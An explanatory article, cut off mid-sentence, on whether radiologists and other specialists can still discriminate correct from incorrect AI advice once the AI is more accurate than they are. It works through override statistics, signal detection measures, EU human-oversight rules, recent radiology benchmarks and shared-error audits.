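# Can experts still tell right AI advice from wrong when the AI is more accurate than they are?

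## What it means for an expert to tell right AI advice from wrong

Specialists in medicine and other fields increasingly work with AI systems that read the same scan, photograph or document as they do. Usually the AI advises and the specialist decides. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's advice. The specialist stays in charge on the understanding that she will override wrong advice and accept right advice. Her discrimination is how much more readily she accepts right advice than wrong advice. It is an open question whether specialists maintain this discrimination once the AI gets more cases right than they do.

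Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and finds nothing wrong. That is her unaided judgement, the answer she reaches before seeing the AI's. The AI then marks a small nodule in the left lung. If she accepts the AI's finding and the "nodule" is only two blood vessels crossing, the patient has an unnecessary CT scan. If she overrides the AI and the nodule is real, a cancer may go untreated for months. She can look at the spot again, and she has some idea of how often the AI is right, but she has to decide before anyone knows which of them is right about this patient.

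### Four combinations in a hundred cases

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she reads 100 X-rays like this one and gets 80 right on her own, while the AI gets 90 right. Each X-ray then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether she was right and whether the AI was right.

| | AI right (90) | AI wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right (80)** | 75: they agree | 5: conflict, she should override |
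| **Expert wrong (20)** | 15: conflict, she should accept | 5: they agree on the wrong answer |

In 75 cases, she and the AI are both right. In another 5, both are wrong. Because an X-ray either shows a nodule or it doesn't, they give the same wrong answer, and these cases look to her just like the 75 where both are right. Where there are many possible diagnoses, the expert and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so siding with either one still gives the patient a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 20 X-ray cases they disagree, and she should accept the AI's answer in 15 and keep her own in 5. Those 20 cases show how well she can judge the AI's advice. Accepting it in the 75 cases where she had already reached the same answer shows her skill at reading X-rays rather than at judging the AI.

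The AI's lead of ten cases in a hundred determines the difference between the two conflict boxes but not their sizes. If the AI got right everything that she got right, the boxes would hold 10 and 0, and every override would be a mistake. If the two never failed on the same X-ray, the boxes would hold 20 and 10, and she would have ten AI errors to catch.

Knowing from its track record that the AI is right nine times in ten gives her a reason to defer to it more often, but that reason applies equally to all 20 conflicts. To find the 5 in which the AI is wrong, she needs some clue in the particular X-ray.

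### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that experts can no longer check a better AI may mean one of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version is that overrides are right less often as the AI improves. A few years earlier, the same radiologist might have had a poorer AI that got 70 of the 100 right. There might again have been 20 conflicts, but with the proportions reversed, so that only she was right in 15 and only the AI was right in 5. If she settles four conflicts in five correctly, whichever side is wrong, she makes 13 overrides with the old AI, of which 12 are right, and 7 with the new one, of which only 4 are right. Her discrimination is the same in both years, but with the new AI she has fewer errors to catch and more chances to reject good advice.

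In the middle version, discrimination itself declines. She used to resist four wrong suggestions in five and now resists three, while she accepts right suggestions as often as before. This could happen because the errors that survive in a better AI are harder to see, or because the AI's explanations for them are more convincing. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues studied chest imaging with advice from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and published their work in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that they found good written rationales led readers to take up correct advice and may also have led them to rely too much on incorrect advice. They also thought expertise might protect readers against a persuasive but wrong rationale, which would make this decline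 less likely, at least for the most experienced.

In the strongest version, the expert tells right advice from wrong no better than chance, accepting both at the same rate. With an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases, the three versions work out as follows.

| | Wrong suggestions she overrides (of 5) | Right suggestions she overrides (of 15) | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination unchanged | 4 | 3 | 91 |
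| Discrimination lower | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| Discrimination at chance | 1 | 3 | 88 |

The AI alone scores 90. A radiologist who can still tell right advice from wrong improves on that score, although three of her seven overrides are mistakes. If she can do no better than chance, she makes the result slightly worse than the AI's alone, and only one in four of her overrides is right, the same rate she would get by overriding the AI at random when they disagree.

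A radiologist who rejects 80% of an AI's correct suggestions and 80% of its wrong ones is telling them apart no better than chance, even though they rarely defer to it. For this reason, researchers who use signal detection theory measure discrimination (as d′, which is 0 at chance) separately from the acceptance threshold, which is the expert's general readiness to take advice.

The three versions are easy to confuse. If a hospital audit found that most overrides of a new AI were mistaken, that would support the weakest version but not show whether the other two are true. If doctors accepted the AI's advice more often than they did last year, that would not settle any of the three, because they could be accepting more right advice, more wrong advice, or both.

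### What the law takes for granted

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI applications. A rule of this kind relies on the overseer being able to notice that something has gone wrong.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four conditions for it to work. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and fitting intentions. The radiologist meets the first condition as long as she can strike the AI's finding from her report. The second, which they call epistemic access, is the one that depends on discrimination, because she has to know when to use that power. She needs enough knowledge to achieve the aim, but it doesn't have to be perfect. By that standard, the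 radiologist in the first row of the table above arguably passes. The one in the last row fails, although she has the same power to override the AI.

Sterz and colleagues also relay an objection from earlier critics that developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, yet those same experts end up overseeing them. They give parts of medical diagnosis as a typical case. They also cite studies in which human operators did catch a machine's errors, and they call the research results mixed. They list other hopes for oversight that have little to do with average accuracy, such as that people are better at weighing ethical considerations or judging a single unusual case. A reviewer who could no longer tell right AI advice from wrong on ordinary diagnoses could still be useful for those reasons, though that is a much narrower job than people usually have in mind when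 they talk about a doctor checking the AI.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists several flawed assumptions about oversight. One is that human operators will inevitably detect and correct any anomaly, which both the organisations that deploy a system and the people it affects may believe. The document disclaims any legal interpretation, so it is not a ruling on Article 14, but it warns that rules based on an oversimplified view of oversight can leave both providers and deployers with unclear duties.

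Two of the EDPS's reasons for failed oversight apply to the radiologist. An operator may feel too poorly qualified to challenge a system that handles complex or specialised data, and may avoid overriding it for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Both would make her more willing to accept advice, even if she still saw its errors. She might suspect that the nodule is two crossing vessels and sign the report anyway. The EDPS adds that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It discusses this under automation bias, which in its narrower sense means accepting a machine's wrong output when one's own examination would have led to the right answer.

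### Where the AI is ahead in 2026

This becomes urgent only when the AI is more accurate than the expert, which in 2026 depends on both the task and the expert.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India maintains a benchmark of difficult radiology cases called Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE). Its first version had 50 cases, drawn from CT, MRI and ordinary X-rays. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports November 2025 scores of 83% for board-certified radiologists, 45% for trainees, and 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in its web interface. Gemini averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. Two months earlier, the best model had scored 30%. So by late 2025, Gemini was more accurate on these cases than a trainee reviewing its answers, but still far less accurate than her supervisor.

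RadLE 2.0 (July 2026) is larger, with 200 cases and 16 models, and scores confidence as well as correctness. Each model rates its certainty from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one given with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" loses no points. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists.

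The radiologists themselves earned just under half the available points, which shows how hard the cases were, so these figures don't indicate performance on routine X-rays. The contrast between the two rankings is still informative for anyone who has to review such a system. The Decoder reports that several of the top commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and that several models would have done much better by declining to answer more often. A radiologist who doubted those top models only when they expressed low confidence would therefore have missed many errors. The EDPS also lists as a flawed assumption the belief that a system will hand unusual cases over to a human.

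Dermatologists were far more accurate than AI models at diagnosing nail disorders in one study. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of 20 cases to 17 dermatologists and four freely available models. The dermatologists named the right diagnosis 70.6% of the time and the models 25.0%. Residents scored 58.3% and nail specialists 85.0%. Even when an answer also counted if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere among the alternatives offered, the models recognised only 13.9% of the tumours, against 74.5% for the dermatologists.

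With a gap that wide, cases in which only the dermatologist is right must outnumber cases in which only the AI is right by about 46 in every hundred. A dermatologist could therefore do well by ignoring the AI at every disagreement, without being able to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. The result should be discounted somewhat, because the study used only twenty cases and its models (GPT-4o, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were well behind the best available when it came out in June 2026. Brand and colleagues also altered the images so that the models could not recognise them from the internet, and they concede that this may have reduced the models' accuracy more than the doctors'.

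Checking text is one task where AI can lead. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a comparison in which a general-purpose model looked for internal errors in the wording of radiology reports. The model worked almost ten times faster than radiologists and found a larger share of the errors (higher recall). High recall can go together with many false alarms, so this result shows a lead on only one measure of accuracy.

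AI accuracy is even higher on exam questions. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Fable 5 answered 99.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, and a new model from the medical software company OpenEvidence, which ran the tests, got all 660 right. At these scores, the "AI wrong" column of the four-way table would hold fewer than one case in a hundred, and a doctor would need to be very sure before overriding the model. OpenEvidence cautions that these benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas in practice a doctor uses it as an aid.

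The boldest claim about AI reading everyday scans comes from a company with a product to sell. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, an announcement of November 2026, describes an internal study of 237,905 CT and X-ray exams that radiologists had originally read without AI. The company's models found additional abnormalities for all 50 conditions tested, raising detection by about 40% on average. In preliminary data, the rate of clinically significant errors was no higher in the AI's draft reports than in the radiologists' originals. Panels of radiologists confirmed the additional findings without knowing the source of each one, a reasonable safeguard. But the 40% counts only cases in which the AI alone was right. The panels also reviewed only cases in which the AI, the original radiologist or both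 had flagged something, so they could not catch a fracture that both had missed.

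## How discrimination is measured, and what an override is worth

When the AI contradicts her, the radiologist in the hundred-case example accepts 12 of its 15 right suggestions and 1 of its 5 wrong ones. Suppose a colleague reads the same X-rays and accepts 14 of the 15 and 3 of the 5. Both decide 16 of the 20 conflicts correctly, so a simple count rates them equally. But she is better at telling right advice from wrong, and he matches her score only because he accepts more advice from an AI that is usually right.

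Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can't be effective unless the overseer reliably detects errors. They use signal detection theory to separate two reasons she might miss one. Her sensitivity may be poor, meaning that wrong outputs look much like right ones to her. Or she may have a response bias against reporting errors, so that she notices something odd and lets it pass. Sensitivity is another name for discrimination, and response bias corresponds to the acceptance threshold. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a quiet tone in noise. A listener who answers "yes" every time never misses a tone, but her answers can't be used to measure her hearing.

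Langer and colleagues apply the same idea to unfair outputs. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs were unfair before anyone can score how well an overseer detected them. In diagnosis, a biopsy or a later scan usually shows which advice was wrong.

### Two acceptance rates, d′ and the threshold

In the standard model, each suggestion gives the radiologist an impression of how convincing it is. Right suggestions convince her more on average, but the impressions overlap, since two crossing vessels can look more like a nodule than some nodules do. The model treats the impressions from right and wrong advice as two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for right advice centered higher on the scale. She accepts every suggestion that convinces her more than a fixed amount, her acceptance threshold, and overrides the rest. Her discrimination, d′, is the distance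 between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

Nobody can observe these impressions, but two rates are enough to work out both numbers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count only the cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Call the share of right advice that she accepts in those cases *r*, and the share of wrong advice *w*. Then

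d′ = z(*r*) − z(*w*)

c = −½ [z(*r*) + z(*w*)]

The function z, which any spreadsheet can calculate, turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

The radiologist's *r* is 12/15, or 0.80, and her *w* is 1/5, or 0.20. Their z values are 0.84 and −0.84, so her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0, which puts her threshold exactly midway. Her colleague has a d′ of 1.25 and a c of −0.88. A negative c means a general readiness to accept advice, and a positive c means a general reluctance.

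Now suppose the hospital tells her how often the AI is right and she becomes more trusting. Over many such conflicts she accepts 95% of the right suggestions and 48.5% of the wrong ones. The z values are 1.64 and −0.04, so d′ is still 1.68, while c has dropped to −0.80. She accepts more than twice as much wrong advice as before, but she discriminates just as well. Somebody who recorded only her responses to wrong advice would have reported that her discrimination had seriously declined.

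Some researchers score overrides instead of acceptances, counting an override of wrong advice as a success and an override of right advice as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so it helps to check which method each study used before comparing their thresholds.

Many studies don't report d′ at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* is typical of a common alternative, which sorts disagreements in a yes/no task into four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives them these names:

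| | Keeps her first answer | Switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right, advice wrong** | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| **First answer wrong, advice right** | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The share of switches in the top row is *w* and the share in the bottom row is *r*, so anyone with all four counts can calculate d′ and c.

Researchers in this field usually say they study "appropriate reliance". According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a standard definition is the ability to discriminate correct from incorrect advice and to act on that discrimination. In practice, this often becomes the rule of accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

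Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this rule leads to contradictions. A person who does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers sort her mistakes by the rule, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The rule also treats every mistake alike, whether the possible answers were about equally likely or one was far more likely.

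Guo and colleagues address this by comparing the expert with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the case, the expert's first answer and the AI's answer. The radiologist accepts 13 of the 20 suggestions that contradict her and ends with 91 right answers in 100. If the X-rays held enough information to settle every conflict, the ideal decision-maker would accept 15 and end with 95. If the ideal decision-maker could accept only 13, two right suggestions would have to be rejected and the score would be 93. The radiologist therefore loses two answers by relying on the AI too little and two more by accepting or rejecting the wrong suggestions. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the most that a person and AI together could gain over the better of the two alone, which here is five answers.

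The radiologist at chance accepts 12 of the 15 right suggestions and 4 of the 5 wrong ones. The same calculation gives a reliance loss of one answer and a discrimination loss of six. This method doesn't assume bell curves, and it measures losses in patients rather than standard deviations. It does need an estimate of how well an ideal reader could do, because real X-rays are often too ambiguous for even that reader to settle every conflict.

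### All cases, or only the disagreements

Guo and colleagues count only disagreements because the reliance level has no meaning when both parties gave the same answer. Similarly, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement. But researchers can also compute d′ over every case, treating agreement as acceptance, and the two results can differ greatly.

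The table shows three ways a radiologist might handle an AI's advice. In this example, she gets 80% of yes/no cases right unaided, and the AI's errors are independent of hers, so it is no more likely to fail on the cases she finds hard.

| | Accepts right / wrong advice in disagreements | d′ in disagreements | Accepts right / wrong advice over all cases | All-case d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes her answer | 0% / 0% | at chance | 80% / 20% | 1.68 |
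| Switches in half of disagreements, at random | 50% / 50% | 0 | 90% / 60% | 1.03 |
| Settles four disagreements in five correctly | 80% / 20% | 1.68 | 96% / 36% | 2.11 |

The radiologist who never changes her answer might as well not have opened the AI's output. Her report still matches the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where it is right, because those are the cases where she is right too, and in only 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Her all-case d′ of 1.68 is entirely a result of her skill at reading X-rays. In disagreements she accepts right and wrong advice equally often, namely never, so she is at chance. (The formula gives no number for her, because z(0) is infinite.)

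Chance performance when she and the AI disagree therefore means only that her second look adds nothing to her first opinion. Her first answer had already contradicted four in five of the AI's errors, but she can't tell those cases from the disagreements in which she was wrong and the AI was right.

That is hard, because she has already used what she saw in the X-ray to reach her first answer. A second look can help if the AI has marked a spot that she overlooked or if its explanation contains an obvious mistake. It can also help without new information, because a yes/no answer doesn't record how sure she was. If she tends to be less sure when she is wrong, she can accept the AI's answer in the cases she doubts and keep her own in the rest.

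The all-case figure matters too, as the random switcher shows. She performs at chance in disagreements, like the radiologist who ignores the AI, but her all-case d′ has fallen from 1.68 to 1.03. Seeing the advice has made her worse at keeping the AI's errors out of her reports. She has also adopted some of its correct answers, so with an accurate enough AI she would still get more cases right than she does alone.

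All of these figures hold only if the expert and the AI make errors independently. When they tend to fail on the same cases, the expert catches fewer of the AI's mistakes with her first answer.

### How studies get it wrong

If a doctor calls an abnormal heart sound normal after seeing the AI do the same, he may have accepted bad advice or misheard the recording himself. Only his unaided judgement can show which, and many studies don't collect it.

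In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. Because the second group gave no initial answer, we can't tell when they would have disagreed with the AI.

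When a study gave advice to one group and none to another, Berger and colleagues estimate acceptance from the difference between the groups. If 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI about a case and 25% of the advised group do, the advice has removed 15 of the 40 points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of about 38%. This is a reasonable workaround, but they set the rate to zero when the whole unadvised group agreed with the AI, which counts the case as a rejection even though there was no disagreement for the advice to change. Such cases are probably more common when the AI is right, which would lower the acceptance rate for right advice and make people look less discriminating than they are.

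Even a proper unaided answer can mislead if it was recorded long before the aided one. In a colonoscopy study that Berger and colleagues include, doctors judged videos without diagnostic advice, then judged them again with it at least two weeks later. People change some of their answers on a second reading even without advice. In a yes/no task, any change after a disagreement makes the doctor's answer match the AI's, so it looks like acceptance. If doctors correct their own mistakes on rereading more often than they change right answers to wrong ones, they will seem to have recognised good advice when they only read the case better the second time.

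Having few wrong suggestions to measure is a worse problem. Schlicker and colleagues presented the heart sounds in blocks of ten, and in the first block the AI was right nine times. Each participant therefore saw one wrong suggestion and accepted either 0% or 100% of the wrong advice, and z has no finite value for either rate. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases, and a rate of 100% with 1 − 0.5/n. With only one case, both become 50%, so the correction removes the difference between participants who accepted the wrong suggestion and those who rejected it.

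Five cases are not much better. If the radiologist accepts 80% of right advice and 1 of 5 wrong suggestions, her d′ is 1.68. If she accepts 2 of the 5, it is 1.09, so her response to a single X-ray is enough to change her rating from a good judge of advice to a mediocre one.

Cases where the AI is wrong and the expert is right become rarer as the AI improves, which makes discrimination harder to measure. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, this happens in 8 cases out of 1,000. To collect 50 such cases, a researcher would need the expert to read about 6,250. Few specialists have time for that, so researchers plant errors in the AI's advice.

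To simulate a malfunction, Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then set its accuracy at 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% over the four blocks. The advice was right for only 20 of the 40 recordings. Participants who believed the 96% figure had good reason to set a low threshold for accepting advice, but that threshold was far too low for the advice they got. An experimenter who picks errors at random will also make the AI fail on easy cases that a good system would never miss, and one who picks subtle errors may make the reviewers look worse than they would at work. In both cases, d′ measures how well reviewers detect the planted errors, which may differ from those a real system would make.

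In the last block of the heart-sound study, every suggestion was wrong. Participants gave the right answer 58% of the time, which in a yes/no task means that they overrode 58% of the suggestions. That sounds like weak but real resistance. But there was no right advice to accept, so the block has no *r* and no d′. Someone who contradicted the AI on principle would have scored 100%. (The researchers had also paired each sound in this block with the picture from a different recording, so participants had one more reason to be suspicious.)

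Averaging experts' acceptance rates before calculating d′ can understate how well each expert discriminates. Wolczynski and colleagues stress that people differ in when they accept contradicting advice, depending on their confidence in their own answer and the AI's stated confidence. For example, two radiologists could each have a d′ of 1.68, although one is wary and accepts 51.5% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice, while the other is trusting and accepts 95% and 48.5%. Their average rates are about 73% and 27%, which give a d′ of only 1.24, lower than either radiologist's own. Berger and colleagues average participants' rates within each dataset before calculating d′, so their figures may be too low wherever participants set very different thresholds for accepting advice. It is safer to calculate d′ for each person first, if each has seen enough wrong advice, or to fit a statistical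 model that lets thresholds vary.

### The chance that an override is right

The earlier comparison of an old AI with a new one showed that overrides can be right less often even when discrimination stays the same. A short formula gives the size of this drop.

Take a yes/no task with independent errors, and call the expert's unaided accuracy *h* and the AI's accuracy *a*. They disagree in two situations. The expert is right and the AI wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*). The expert is wrong and the AI right with probability (1 − *h*)*a*. So when they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one in error is

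*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*]

This exceeds one half when *h*(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 − *h*)*a*. Multiplying out gives *h* − *ha* > *a* − *ha*, so the condition is that *h* is greater than *a*. When the AI becomes more accurate than the expert, the typical disagreement changes from probably the AI's mistake to probably hers.

For an expert who is right 80% of the time, the figures are:

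| AI accuracy | Only expert right (per 100 cases) | Only AI right (per 100 cases) | Chance that the AI is wrong, given disagreement | All-case d′ of her unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24 | 14 | 0.63 | 1.68 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 18 | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 19 | 0.17 | 1.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 0.04 | 1.68 |

An expert who always kept her own answer would see the predictive value of her overrides fall from 63% to 4%. Her all-case d′ would stay at 1.68 in every row, because her first answer agrees with 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice however much there is of each. She is exactly the same reader throughout. (The example with 100 X-rays gave 5 conflicts in 20, or 25%, at an AI accuracy of 90%. That is below the 31% here because she and the AI shared some of their failures.)

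A useful second look makes an expert's overrides more likely to be right, but that likelihood still falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If she settles four in five disagreements correctly, 64% of her overrides are right when the AI is 90% accurate, 46% when it is 95% accurate and 14% when it is 99% accurate.

Finding each error also takes more work when the AI is more accurate. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that experts spend considerable time on advice that contradicts them, and that developers mostly ignore this time. For each disagreement in which the AI is wrong, the expert has to reconsider about 1.6 disagreements with the 70% AI and about 26 with the 99% AI.

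Whether her work is still worthwhile depends on the goal. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible definitions of successful oversight: the expert and AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the expert alone. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants scored lower with its help, at 81%. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

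*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

In a yes/no task, synergy requires more than half of the radiologist's overrides to be right, because each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's total and each mistaken one takes one away. With the 95% AI, the radiologist whose overrides are right 46% of the time reaches 94.4% accuracy, slightly below the AI alone.

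She can fix this without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues calculate that a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that accepting more advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate. If she moves to the trusting threshold from earlier, she accepts 95% of right advice and 48.5% of wrong advice. Her d′ stays at 1.68 and her accuracy rises to 96.1%, which is higher than the AI's, although she now accepts about 29 of its errors per 1,000 cases, up from 18.

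### How sure she has to be

In practice, an expert judges each piece of AI advice separately rather than choosing what share to accept. When she reads an X-ray, she has to decide whether she is sure enough to contradict the AI about it.

Before an expert sees the AI's answer, her evidence, including how common the condition is in patients like this one, favours one diagnosis by certain odds. An AI that is right with probability *a*, whichever answer it gives, contributes odds of *a*/(1 − *a*) in favour of its answer. If the two sources of evidence are independent and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should override the AI only when her odds are greater than the AI's, which are 9 to 1 for a 90% accurate AI and 19 to 1 for a 95% accurate one. An expert who feels 90% sure of her own reading has odds of 9 to 1, so she should still give way to the 95% accurate AI.

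The rule works only if she knows her own odds, and experts can be overconfident. It also treats the AI as equally reliable on every case. If she has good reason to think the AI does worse on X-rays like this one, because the patient has had surgery or the image is poor, she should use its accuracy on such cases instead, which may be far lower than 95%.

When one error is worse than the other, the case for overriding the AI changes a great deal. Suppose missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. The 95%-accurate AI calls an X-ray clear, but the radiologist's own evidence favours a nodule by 3 to 1. Combined, the odds are 19 to 3 against a nodule, so the chance of one is about 14%. About six in seven such overrides will be wrong, but she should still order the scan, because a 14% chance of a harm ten times as great outweighs an 86% chance of the smaller one. If the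 AI instead marks a nodule and she thinks there is none, her own evidence would have to be 190 to 1 against a nodule before she dismissed it.

With equal costs again, we can calculate what an expert would do if she followed the rule perfectly. The calculation assumes that she is right 80% of the time, that her evidence follows the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, and that she always knows exactly how strong that evidence is.

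| AI accuracy | Odds her evidence must exceed | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 to 1 | 252 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 140 | 73% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 46 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 14 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.5 | 63% |

She overrides a quarter of the 70% AI's answers but only about one in 2,000 of the 99% AI's. She also adds fewer right answers to the AI's total as it gets more accurate, about 18 per 1,000 cases with the 90% AI, 5 per 1,000 with the 95% AI and roughly 1 per 10,000 with the 99% AI. Her d′ in disagreements, however, drifts up from about 0.9 to 1.3, because the evidence left after her first answer no longer forms two equal bell curves, so the formula is only approximate.

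A hospital that tracked this expert through increasingly accurate versions of an AI would see her overrides almost disappear. If she instead kept overriding as she always had, most of her overrides would be mistakes. Neither result alone would show that she had become worse at telling right advice from wrong. To test that, the hospital would need her unaided judgements, along with enough disagreements where the AI was right and enough where it was wrong.

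## Which errors remain when the AI improves

A nodule half hidden behind a rib is hard for a radiologist to see on an X-ray, and it may also be hard for an AI reading the same image. Shared difficulty, the tendency of expert and AI to fail on the same cases, makes her own reading a weaker check on the AI.

As an AI improves, its remaining errors could become harder for experts to catch. This will happen if the errors it loses first are the ones experts catch easily. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) warn that a model can improve on average while its errors shift toward the kinds of cases that clinicians also get wrong. They propose an audit for hospitals but don't measure this shift. They cite a precedent in software, where engineers assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs. In a 1986 experiment, 27 such versions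 went through a million tests each and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Theorists had already explained that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others for any program.

### An example with easy and hard cases

Suppose that 80% of yes/no cases are easy and 20% are hard. The expert gets 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones right, or 86% overall. An older AI gets 80% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones right, or 74% overall. A newer AI gets 99% and 70% right, or 93.2% overall. Within each group, each AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the expert is right or wrong. Its errors are correlated with the expert's only because both do worse on hard cases.

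| Per 1,000 cases | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors on easy cases | 160 | 8 |
| AI errors on hard cases | 100 | 60 |
| Hard share of AI errors | 38% | 88% |
| AI errors that the expert's unaided judgement contradicts | 202 of 260 (78%) | 37.6 of 68 (55%) |
| Right outputs that her unaided judgement agrees with | 658 of 740 (89%) | 822.4 of 932 (88%) |
| All-case d′ of her unaided judgement | 1.98 | 1.32 |

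The newer AI still makes 8 of the older AI's 160 errors on easy cases and 60 of its 100 errors on hard cases. The expert contradicts 95% of either AI's errors on easy cases and half of those on hard cases. She therefore contradicts 202 of the older AI's 260 errors (152 + 50), but only 37.6 of the newer AI's 68 (7.6 + 30). Her d′ falls from 1.98 (z(0.889) − z(0.223)) to 1.32 (z(0.882) − z(0.447)). If her errors were independent of the AI's, her d′ would be 2.16 with both AIs.

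Within each group, her discrimination is the same with both AIs. Her d′ is 3.29 on easy cases and zero on hard cases, because on hard cases she agrees with half of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones. The pooled d′ falls only because a larger share of the AI's errors now comes from the hard cases, where she is guessing.

The newer AI makes 60 of its 68 errors on hard cases, where the expert is at chance. On those cases she contradicts 30 of the errors, but also 70 of the AI's 140 right answers. Her overall d′ is still 1.32, and someone who saw only that figure might think she was a fair check on the AI.

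When the expert and the newer AI disagree on a hard case, she is right 30% of the time. The AI is wrong on 30% of all hard cases, so her disagreement doesn't help identify its errors. On easy cases, she is right in only 16% of disagreements, but the AI is wrong on just 1% of easy cases overall, so an error is 16 times as likely as usual when she disagrees.

The expert's unaided judgement would contradict 86% of wrong advice that researchers planted at random, but only 55% of the newer AI's own errors.

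Shared difficulty can also be expressed as the ratio of how often the expert and the AI are both wrong to how often they would be if their errors were independent. With the newer AI, independent errors would coincide in 14% × 6.8%, or 0.95%, of cases. In the example both are wrong in 3.04% of cases, so the ratio is 3.2. With the older AI it is 1.6. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to calculate this ratio on their own cases before they adopt a language model, and suggest 1.2 as a possible upper limit. Such an audit needs many cases. In their own example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Even if those errors were independent, the pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a count of the errors shared by a language model and its own unaided clinicians.

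### How experts do on the cases the AI gets wrong

The available studies each compare experts with an AI at a single point in time. They can show whether the AI's errors fall on cases that are hard for people, but not whether this becomes more common as the AI improves. A full test would run successive versions of one AI on a set of cases that experts had read unaided.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) compared ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. The method in the title shows the physician four other X-rays with the same diagnosis. Of the 69 physicians in the study, 25 were radiologists and the rest worked in fields such as emergency medicine and surgery. Each physician read 12 of 24 images, three of those 12 without AI, and chose from 14 possible answers for each. The researchers picked the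 images so that the AI was right on two thirds of them.

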